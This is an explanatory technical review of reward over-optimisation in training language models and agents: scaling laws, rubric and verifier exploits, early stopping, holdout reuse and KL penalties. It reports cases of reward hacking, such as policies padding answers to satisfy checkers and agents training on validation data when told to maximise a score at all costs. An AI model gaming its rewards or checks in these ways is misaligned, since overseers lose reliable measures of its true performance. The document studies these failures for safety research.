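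Dependence between the error and V can also spoil selection when every error is light-tailed. Suppose V is normal with variance 1. Outputs with V between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The proxy is perfectly accurate for the best outputs, but almost every extreme score comes from a mediocre output with a large positive error. As selection becomes more extreme, the average V of the selected outputs approaches 1. It would rise without limit if every output's error came from the same normal distribution.

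### What developers would have to measure

To tell which case a real system is in, developers would need to know how V and X are jointly distributed among the highest-scoring outputs. They can't learn this from a reward model's average accuracy, because ordinary outputs dominate the average. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* reports measurements of reward models' tails that are consistent with light-tailed error, but warns that future rewards may differ. Reward scores alone cannot establish that the error is light-tailed, so someone has to judge the outputs. The error X is the proxy score U minus the true value V, so an output with an ordinary score can have an enormous error if its true value is terrible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that when scores have no long upper tail, the tail of large positive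 errors is essentially the tail of very bad outcomes.

Maier and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify the tail in advance, and sampling has limits. If developers check 3,000 outputs and find no exploits, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 outputs is an exploit. An optimiser that selects one output in a million could still find one. A more informative test is to judge outputs from the optimised policy, and to repeat this as optimisation increases.

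*Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning models, proposes two measures for tracking this process during training. One is the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of recent outputs. It should stay near 1 if the reward is healthy, and a drift towards 0 or below is a warning sign. The other, the *regret gap*, is the gain in proxy reward minus the gain in true reward, after the true gain is converted into proxy points. The conversion rate comes from the first tenth of training, when the two rewards are assumed to rise together. If the proxy gains 2 points for every point of true reward in that period, a later total gain of 6 proxy points and 3 true points gives a gap of 0, while 6 proxy points and 1 true point give a gap of 4.

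The correlation could raise false alarms because, in the benign form, it falls to zero among top scorers while true value keeps rising. The regret gap avoids this problem in the normal model, where true value rises by a constant fraction of the proxy's rise. But if the policy is already exploiting a flaw during the first tenth of training, that exploitation will be built into the exchange rate as if it were normal. Both measures also require a separate estimate of true reward throughout training, and they will miss any flaw that this estimate shares with the proxy.

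## What experiments measure as optimisation increases

Most measurements of over-optimisation use a version of the method that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges and smaller reward models serve as the proxies.

### Rise, peak and decline

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring answer always counted as the better one. The researchers generated 100,000 such comparisons and kept a tenth for testing. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores during optimisation. They shifted the scores so that the reference policy's average was zero.

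The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. In their reinforcement learning runs, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The fitted gold scores are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

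where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the method and the proxy.

If value and error were normally distributed, the best-of-n curve would be close to a straight line in d. The b term measures how far the real curve bends below that line. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the bend to extremal Goodhart.

Both formulas came from trial and error, not from a theory. But the best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right for very small changes, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

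### Where the curves turn

The slope of the gold score is zero at the turning point. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, which is zero when d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the turning point | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the turning point | a²/(4b) | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
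| d where the gold score is back at zero | a/b | e^(a/b) |

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws for each answer. It returns to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion draws. Nobody would run best-of-n that far, so it can waste effort and lose some quality but is unlikely to undo all its gains.

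Reinforcement learning can reach a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at about 55 nats and returns to zero at about 400. The position of the peak is also more sensitive to the coefficients. Raising a/b by 10%, from 3 to 3.3, increases the KL divergence at the peak by 82%, compared with only 21% for best-of-n.

The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two scores but reaches a higher peak gold score.

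Gao and colleagues also used the formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new labels and retraining the reward model at intervals. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same in every round, the final gold score is

R(d) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The turning point then comes at k times the value of d, and the peak is k times as high. This is an extrapolation, and it cannot hold for very large k, because each round would be too short for the formula to apply.

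### Bigger reward models, bigger policies and more data

With the policy and the amount of data held fixed, larger reward models had a smaller coefficient b under both methods. The change was smooth enough to predict the peak gold score from the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient a fitted reward models of every size.

Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both policies. These findings rest on only two policy sizes.

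More comparisons helped only above a threshold of about 2,000, below which reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686. Training on the same 2,000 four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues did not find a simple law for how the curves depend on the amount of data.

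### What 500 times more data buys

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose such a law. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, meaning the most KL divergence the policy may use, then the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

In the theoretical model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed value with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of answers is relevant to each prompt. Two separate limits apply.

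The first comes from the KL budget. A policy with a budget of K can be about as selective as someone who picks the best of e^K answers, and the best of N normal draws is about σ√(2 log N) above average. The proof uses a general inequality for KL divergence, which implies that for any positive number t,

t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the limit as tight as possible, gives a gain of at most σ√(2K).

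The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Since the values are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other answer. On average, the policy therefore cannot beat the best of those 2pM answers, which limits the gain to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Whichever limit is lower applies. Aouad and colleagues show that a suitable set of comparisons comes close to that limit. If developers take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, they learn the full ranking of those answers. The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so this reduces the gain by a factor of only about √2. Random mistakes in the labels do not change how fast the gain grows.

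The theorem alone does not predict a decline in the gold score. In the construction, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each answer's value given the labels, and optimising a correct estimate does no harm on average, so a budget much above log(pM) is merely useless. For the gold score to fall, the reward model must overrate some of the answers that optimisation favours, as in the earlier example in which developers did not know about a flaw that added 10 points.

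Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score for each proxy.

For the smallest proxy, straight lines in √(log M) and log M explained almost the same share of the variation in this peak (99.2% and 99.0%), and more than lines in √M (80.3%) or M (57.1%). With noisy labels, which reversed about a third of the comparisons, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The evidence for √(log M) over log M comes mainly from the two larger proxies, where the difference was statistically significant with noiseless labels.

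Increasing the number of comparisons M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. The fitted line also has a constant term, so the gain in gold reward need not rise by exactly 40%. A further 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would add about 77% as much reward as the first. If the gain were linear in log M instead, the second increase would add as much as the first. Under either formula, each additional unit of reward requires multiplying the number of comparisons.

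The experiment does not fully match the theory. In the theory, comparisons provide no information about answers they do not include, but the experiment's reward models had to score answers to prompts they had never seen. The experiment also tested the data limit more than the KL limit, since 8,192 draws amount to only about 8 nats. It selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

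### Other algorithms and more capable agents

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the policy directly on the comparisons, making preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable relative to the reference policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two similar methods on summarising Reddit posts, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of constraint on KL divergence. GPT-4 was the gold judge, comparing each summary with one from the dataset.

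The win rate again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Under loose constraints, it peaked after the model had seen only a quarter of the data and began falling before the end of the first pass, so the model was getting worse while it was still seeing new examples, not only after memorising old ones.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but the best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d, fitted about as well. The hump is therefore better established than the exact formula for it. Unlike Gao and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues found that policy size had a clear effect. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with one of the three methods.

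In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had earlier studied more capable agents in simulations rather than text. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing a patient's blood glucose and playing the video game Riverraid. They varied the size of the network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. With five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the agents grew more capable. In four of those, it fell abruptly at some network size because the agent switched to a different strategy.

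In one traffic simulation, the intended objective was a short average journey, but the proxy was high average speed. Smaller neural networks let the cars they controlled merge onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped those cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the stopped cars made no progress on their journeys.

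Gao's curves are smooth and Pan's results are not, but the experiments varied different things. Gao and colleagues mainly followed one policy as it moved gradually away from its starting point, whereas Pan and colleagues compared separately trained agents. Some strategies may be available only to an agent above a certain size, so a smooth curve for one model is weak evidence about what a much more capable one will do. But greater capability did not always cause harm. When one proxy in Riverraid rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks generally scored better on the real game too.

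### Grading rubrics

Many developers now use rubrics, which list criteria for each prompt, to train models on open-ended tasks. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric makes the reward easier to inspect than a single learned score, but experiments in 2026 found the same rise and fall.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. A weaker judge supplied the reward, and every 20 steps a stronger judge from another company graded answers to a separate set of questions. For the largest model's medical answers, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined by a few points, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by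 step 600.

A constant difference in strictness between two judges could explain a gap between their scores, but not one score falling while the other rises. Yang and colleagues also tried removing a random third or half of the criteria from the reward at each step. On science questions, this left the largest model with a final gold score of about 53% instead of 46%, which reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

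A policy can exploit either the judge's mistakes or the rubric's omissions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by training against a weak judge and a strong one, then asking three leading models to check the results. They measured how often all three models rejected a criterion that the training judge had newly started to accept. With the weak judge on medical questions, this rate rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

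The strong judge did not solve the second problem. The three models preferred the trained policy's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's on 78.4% when they compared answers without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. The result resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which optimisation sacrifices whatever the proxy omits.

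*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a more severe decline, which went beyond the loss of earlier gains. Rubric training raised coverage by 5 points, but appropriateness, measured by criteria held out from training, fell by 28 points to less than half its level before optimisation. This held for both model sizes and in every repetition.

### Accurate judges can be poor teachers

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal test loss would be equally robust to optimisation, and found weak evidence for this. Later results count against this as a general rule. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship, among models of the same size, between accuracy at predicting preferences and the quality of the policy.

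Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that a more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. They trained AI judges of between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters to predict which of two stories a 32-billion-parameter gold model would prefer. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before deciding, and others gave only a verdict. At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories. But when the researchers used the judges to train policies to write new stories, the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons.

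In one run, a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold model on 83.2% of the fixed pairs, while the same model without judge training agreed on 60%. The policy trained by the more accurate judge rose to a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501. When it reached 501, the policy trained by the less accurate judge was at 542. On the usual Elo scale, the 302-point fall means that the first policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with its later version.

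These results confirm that a judge's accuracy on fixed examples can be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. They do not establish that reasoning makes judges less effective at training policies, because the two kinds of judge also had different training. A smaller check with another gold model was inconclusive.

### Automatic checkers

An automatic checker can err in the same way every time, so the policy can learn to exploit the error. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) reports that realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and software tool calls allowed optimisation to find answers with high reward but low correctness.

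If a checker accepts a share p of a policy's answers and a share q of those accepted answers is wrong, then correctness is p(1 − q). If training raises acceptance from 50% to 90% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 20% to 60%, correctness falls from 40% to 36%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes training runs with this pattern. When half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, average correctness fell throughout the recorded training. In other runs, it began to fall only later.

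*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of checker error in a setting where the true reward could be computed exactly. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. Since there were only 124,416 possible situations, a program could determine which features of the request mattered. The researchers trained the model for 150 steps on each checker, starting from a true reward of 0.731.

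| What the checker rewards | Chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations | Its own final score | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true score | 0% | Same as the true score | 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 21% | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Citing the features that matter, with no penalty for extra ones | 13% | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Stating the right decision | 50% | 1.000 | 0.714 |

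The second and third checkers did not penalise padding, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one late example it cited eight features when only three mattered. The last checker gave full reward to nearly every explanation because nearly all of them stated the right decision, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

Some faulty checkers did little or no harm, including one that confused similar features and an AI judge that mostly ranked explanations in the right order. The harm depended on whether the checker rated worse explanations more highly and the model could easily learn to write them. Arunkumar and colleagues could estimate this before training by giving each checker pairs of test explanations. When they repeated the experiment with other models and settings, the checker that rewarded citing enough features did damage in all ten runs, but the amount varied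 for reasons they could not explain.

### What gold scores leave out

In most of these experiments, the gold score comes from another AI model, which also makes mistakes. In one of Gao's examples, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, "A sponge" scored highest on a small proxy, and its gold score was 0.48. With more optimisation, the highest-scoring answer out of 30,000 was a muddled description of a pothole, yet its gold score was higher, at 0.55.

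*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides some evidence that related judges share flaws. A judge from the same family as the training judge measured a smaller decline than judges from other families. After training, the same-family judge accepted answers that an outside judge rejected on nearly half of the physician-written criteria, up from about a quarter before training. Experiments in which the training and evaluation models are closely related may therefore underestimate over-optimisation. Exact checkers avoid this problem, but they exist only for simple enough tasks.

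The experiments also cover a narrow range of outputs. Best-of-n can make any particular answer at most n times as likely as before. If the reference policy gives a disastrous answer once in a billion attempts, best-of-60,000 will select that answer at most 0.006% of the time, however highly the proxy scores it. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, but the policies in these experiments could only write summaries, stories and explanations, or control a simulation. They could produce padded medical advice or a simulated traffic jam, but nothing irreversible. The measured declines show that optimising a flawed proxy can make outputs worse, but not how bad the worst output would be if the same policy could take actions with serious consequences.

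## Whether early stopping can find the turning point

Early stopping is easy once developers know where the turning point is. They save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one from that point. Researchers with a gold reward can find the turning point at the peak of its curve, as Aouad and colleagues did. Other developers have only the proxy's curve, which can keep rising smoothly through the turning point. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove that some limited level of optimisation is beneficial in their model, but the proof does not specify that level. Byrnes doubts that some future systems would pass through a good stage at all.

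The training loss is little better as a guide. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared stopping rules on simulated training runs, some of which over-optimised their reward. A rule that stopped a run when its loss levelled off caught 38% of the over-optimised runs. It also stopped 25% of the healthy ones, because the loss levelled off at about the same time in both. A rule that stopped a run after two consecutive falls in a separate quality score caught 99% of the over-optimised runs and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. But the simulation assumes that the quality score tracks true value, and such a score is hard to obtain.

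### A stopping rule from geometry

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule that requires knowing only an upper limit on how far the true reward differs from the proxy. They study agents in environments with a finite number of states and actions. Any policy can then be described by a list of numbers showing how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less.

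If we treat these frequencies as coordinates, each policy is a point. Together the points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners, usually in many dimensions. A policy's average reward is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the reward for the corresponding action and state. A reward therefore corresponds to a direction, and policies further in that direction have a higher average reward. If the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward is zero, the two rank all policies in the same order.

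Suppose optimisation starts inside the polytope and always moves in whichever available direction raises the proxy fastest. At first it moves straight in the proxy's direction, and true reward rises too if its direction is less than 90° from the proxy's. When the path reaches a face, where the frequency of some action has fallen to zero, it has to turn and continue along the face. It turns again at each new face. The proxy still rises, but more slowly, because the path now points further from the proxy's direction. The path may also point away from the true reward's direction, in which case true reward falls.

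Developers do not know the true reward's direction, but suppose they know that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. A step at an angle α to the proxy could then be as much as α + θ away from the true reward. True reward can fall only if this total exceeds 90°, so the step is safe as long as α is at most 90° − θ. Developers can work out α from the proxy alone, because the proxy's gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos α. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

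proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × gain per unit of distance straight in the proxy's direction

For θ = 30°, sin θ is 0.5. A step is safe while it lies within 60° of the proxy's direction, and optimisation stops once the proxy rises less than half as fast as it did at the start. The table gives the gains per unit of distance, with both rewards scaled to the same size.

| Angle between the step and the proxy | Gain in proxy | Lowest possible gain in true reward | Highest possible gain in true reward |
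|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 40° | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 80° | 0.17 | −0.34 | 0.64 |

Along a path of steepest ascent, the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases, so once one step is unsafe, all later steps are too. Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping before the first unsafe step gives the best worst-case true reward of any point on the path. However, stopping there can also mean missing an improvement in true reward. The step at 80° in the last row of the table might reduce true reward, but it might also raise it considerably.

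### The cost of the guarantee

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states. They made the proxies by blending the true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The declines tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward and when the agent gave more weight to the future.

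With the correct angle, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. Much of this loss was unnecessary, because four-fifths of the experiments had no decline to prevent. Even among the runs that did decline, the fitted trend suggests that stopping early left the true reward higher on average only if the decline would have exceeded about a fifth of the reward's full range.

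The guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger than developers think, and in the worst case the result is as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data, or from expensive measurements such as expert judgement. This is difficult because the angle depends on every action in every state, including actions the current policy rarely takes.

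Suppose an agent picks one of 100 actions. The proxy is right about 99 of them, of which 50 are worth 1 and 49 are worth −1. The last is worth −20, but the proxy scores it at 2. If the agent starts by picking at random, its average true value is −0.19. Steepest ascent on the proxy first eliminates the 49 actions worth −1, which raises the average to 0.39. It then moves in a direction 84° from the proxy's, towards always picking the last action, and the average true value falls towards −20.

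The angle between the two rewards is about 75°, so the rule permits only steps within 15° of the proxy and stops in time, at 0.39. But developers who compared the rewards on only the 99 ordinary actions would measure an angle of zero. Even with a 5° safety margin, the rule would then permit steps up to 85° from the proxy, and the agent would end up at −20.

A more promising use of the rule is for deciding when developers need more information. Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that improves the proxy whenever the next step would be unsafe, then continues with a smaller limit on the angle. It reaches the best policy if each new limit is correct and the limits shrink to zero. Applying this procedure to a language model would be much harder than applying it to a grid, because developers would have to estimate how often the model takes each action in a vast number of situations.

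### Data budgets, correlations and forecasts

Aouad and colleagues derive a simpler rule from their limit on what can be learned from a given amount of preference data. Developers should stop optimising when the KL divergence from the reference policy reaches about log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers relevant to a typical prompt. With 300,000 comparisons, the stopping point is 12.6 nats if p is 1, but only 5.7 nats if p is one in a thousand.

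This rule does not require measuring true reward during training. But p is a simplification that developers cannot observe directly, and the formula describes how the budget should grow, not its exact value. The rule also assumes that the comparisons reflect true value. If labellers prefer flattery, collecting more of their comparisons increases the budget without correcting the preference. The experiments tested how the height of the peak grows with the amount of data, but not whether stopping at log(pM) finds the peak.

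A weakness of monitoring the correlation between proxy and true reward is that it requires the true reward. *Better Call Reward* tried this monitoring on an 8-billion-parameter language model that answered yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the share of responses that gave an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 11%. Responses grew to the length limit, which may have cut off the final answer.

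The correlation stayed near zero throughout. Developers could have seen from this that the proxy was useless, but the correlation never fell from a healthy level, so it could not mark a turning point. Accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476. This was within the first tenth of training, which counts as healthy under the regret gap. The KL divergence was still below 0.01 nats at step 45, so a budget of several nats would not have stopped the run by then either.

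Every question in this study had a known answer, so the researchers could also plot accuracy directly. Accuracy is a clearer signal for stopping than a correlation. Where true judgements are expensive, the correlation may have to come from a small sample, which makes it unreliable. With 128 outputs, two unrelated rewards can show a correlation of 0.15 or −0.15 by chance.

Some researchers look for signs of reward hacking instead. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), early stopping guided by a hacking detector produced better answers than a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4. In *SimHack* (2026), Deng, Bie and Ponomareva try to forecast reward hacking before training begins. They define its onset as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploit a known flaw. Their simulator learned from ten training runs of a small model and predicted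 the median onset across runs of a larger one with an average error of 11.3%. Estimating that median from five real runs of the larger model gave a larger error, 23.5%, because the onset varied so much between runs.

A stopping point that worked once may therefore fail the next time. It may also fail for a different model. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), most models learned to exploit a proxy within 100 steps, but one hardly ever exploited it. Forecasts of this kind also need a detector that recognises the exploit, and true value may start to fall well before half of all attempts use it.

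### When the check becomes a proxy

Developers who have a good check rarely use it only once. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a score on held-out data is a fair estimate only if nobody has used that data to choose the model, and it lists checking a stopping condition among the uses that can break this requirement. If a developer keeps the best-scoring of 20 checkpoints, that score tends to be too high because the choice partly selects for luck.

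In theory the effect can be large. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), a designer who sees how each of i models scores on a test set of N examples can inflate the score by on the order of √(i/N). For 100 models and 10,000 examples, that is around ten percentage points. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 models on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 models were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high.

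In practice, ordinary reuse of validation data often does less harm. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting to the validation score in about 60% of searches for good training settings. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models for eight tasks over up to several hundred rounds, with a validation score after each. The validation scores stayed close to the scores on data the agents never saw. A fresh agent could usually match the result from a 32-token description, which suggests the successful strategies contained little information about the particular validation examples.

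But when the researchers gave the agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs, some trained their models on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data.

One remedy is to tell the agents only whether each model beat the previous best. When Bertran and colleagues tried this, the agents performed at least as well as with full scores. Giving less feedback also limits how far the final model's validation accuracy can be from its true accuracy. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 attempts and seven improvements, the gap is at most 4.7 percentage points with 95% confidence.

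These remedies deal with luck in the choice of examples. They do not help if the check measures the wrong thing, but how developers use a flawed check still matters. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, imagines that 10% of training methods produce a model with the intended goals. A test passes 90% of these models and 10% of the others. If developers train models by randomly chosen methods and discard those that fail, half of the models that pass will have the intended goals:

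0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

If they instead train a model to pass the test, the chance should stay near 10%, under the post's assumption that a bad model needs only a small change to pass. Even selection helps little when the test is weak. If only 1% of methods work and good models are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones, about 2% of the models that pass will be good.

Early stopping has the advantage of being closer to selection than to training on the test. But the calculation requires independent attempts, and checkpoints from one run are not independent. If a model learned a bad goal early in training, all the later checkpoints may share it, and a test that misses it once is likely to keep missing it.

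### Optimisation that continues after training

A system can keep optimising the proxy when people use it, even after training stops. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and returns the one that the same reward model scores highest. This leaves the policy unchanged, but it can push the final output past the turning point. Suppose training stops when one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model, and that such answers always get the highest score. If the system draws 100 answers for each response, 9.5% of its responses will be exploits. With 1,000 draws, the figure is 63%.

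An agent can also search by trying something, looking at the score and trying again. In the study by Bertran and colleagues, the agents that trained on validation data searched this way while their own weights stayed fixed. Stopping the agents' own training earlier might have made them less capable, but it would not have limited how long they searched.

Developers therefore need to check the whole system with as much search as it will have in use. A coding agent that behaves well with ten attempts at each task may find a way to cheat with a thousand. Developers can also limit the number of attempts or the planning time, which amounts to early stopping at run time. But the turning point may differ from task to task, and developers cannot check every task in advance. Search can also filter out some exploits if it uses a more accurate grader than the one used in training.

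### Harm that a checkpoint cannot undo

Most stopping rules detect a decline only after it has begun. The rule in Zhang and colleagues' simulation checks quality after every 15% of training and stops after two falls in a row, so a run typically continues for about a quarter of its planned length after the peak. This wastes computing power but does little other damage if the model has only been answering test questions, because developers can restore the best checkpoint. If an agent has meanwhile deleted someone's data or published malicious code, restoring its earlier weights does not undo that.

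Rare harms are especially hard to catch in time. Suppose further training makes a model better at almost every task but introduces a one-in-100,000 chance of an irreversible accident on each task. A check on 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of finding no accidents, and the average score improves. A million tasks in deployment would cause about ten accidents.

The rule of Karwowski and colleagues is better suited to irreversible harm because it stops before a decline is possible, but it protects only average true value. In the example with 100 actions, the agent starts with a 1% chance of taking the action worth −20. When the rule stops optimisation at the right place, average true value has improved, but that chance has risen to 2.9%. Stopping there would not be safe if the action were irreversible.

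### Where early stopping is suitable

Early stopping works best when developers can measure true value often, the system does little further optimisation once deployed, and mistakes can be reversed. Image classification usually meets all three conditions, which is one reason early stopping has worked well there. AI systems that act on their own often meet none of these conditions.

| Setting | Measure of true value | Optimisation after training | Can developers undo mistakes? | Use of early stopping |
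|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Correct labels for new images | None | Usually | Well suited |
| Chatbot that only answers questions | Fresh human judgements | Little, unless it selects among many answers | Often | Can catch declines that judges notice |
| Coding agent in an isolated test environment | Hidden tests and expert review | Often extensive | Yes, by resetting the environment | Useful if the checks include the same amount of search |
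| Agent with access to outside systems | Partial and often delayed | Often extensive | Often not | Not enough on its own |
| System whose work people cannot judge | None that is reliable | Varies | They may not notice the mistake | No dependable signal to stop |

A system can move from one row to another without further training. For example, a chatbot becomes an agent once its developer connects it to a browser and a bank account. Even if it passed every earlier check on its answers, those checks provide little evidence of how it will use the browser and the account.

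## Whether regularisation keeps a model where its proxy is reliable

Whereas early stopping limits how long optimisation runs, regularisation penalises some changes to the model more than others, in the hope of keeping the model where the proxy is still accurate. The usual method is the KL penalty, which subtracts β · KL(π ‖ π₀) from the average reward of the policy π, where π₀ is the reference policy.

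### What the KL penalty does

The best policy under this objective is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for output y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, rearrange the formula to give r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z, and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

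β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses this solution as a simplified model of training against a reward, although real training only approximates it.

Suppose the reference policy exploits a flaw in the reward model once in a million answers, and an exploit scores 10 points more than any other answer. For simplicity, assume all other answers score the same.

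| β | How much the odds of an exploit grow | Share of answers that are exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 148 times | 0.015% |
| 1 | 22,000 times | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 485 million times | 99.8% |

An output with reference probability p becomes common once its extra reward exceeds β · log(1/p). For a one-in-a-million output, log(1/p) is 13.8, so an output that rare with an extra reward of 10 becomes common once β falls below 10/13.8, or about 0.72. To choose a safe β, developers would need to know roughly how rare the worst exploit is and how much the reward model overrates it.

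### Whether the penalty beats early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained policies with several strengths of KL penalty. At a given KL divergence from the reference policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score, so it widened the gap between the two. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training earlier would have done. Gao and colleagues therefore ran all their other reinforcement learning experiments without a penalty, though they warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to training settings.

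The training algorithm Gao and colleagues used also discouraged large steps away from recent versions of the policy. This indirectly slowed the policy's drift from the reference policy and seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did, though they could not explain why.

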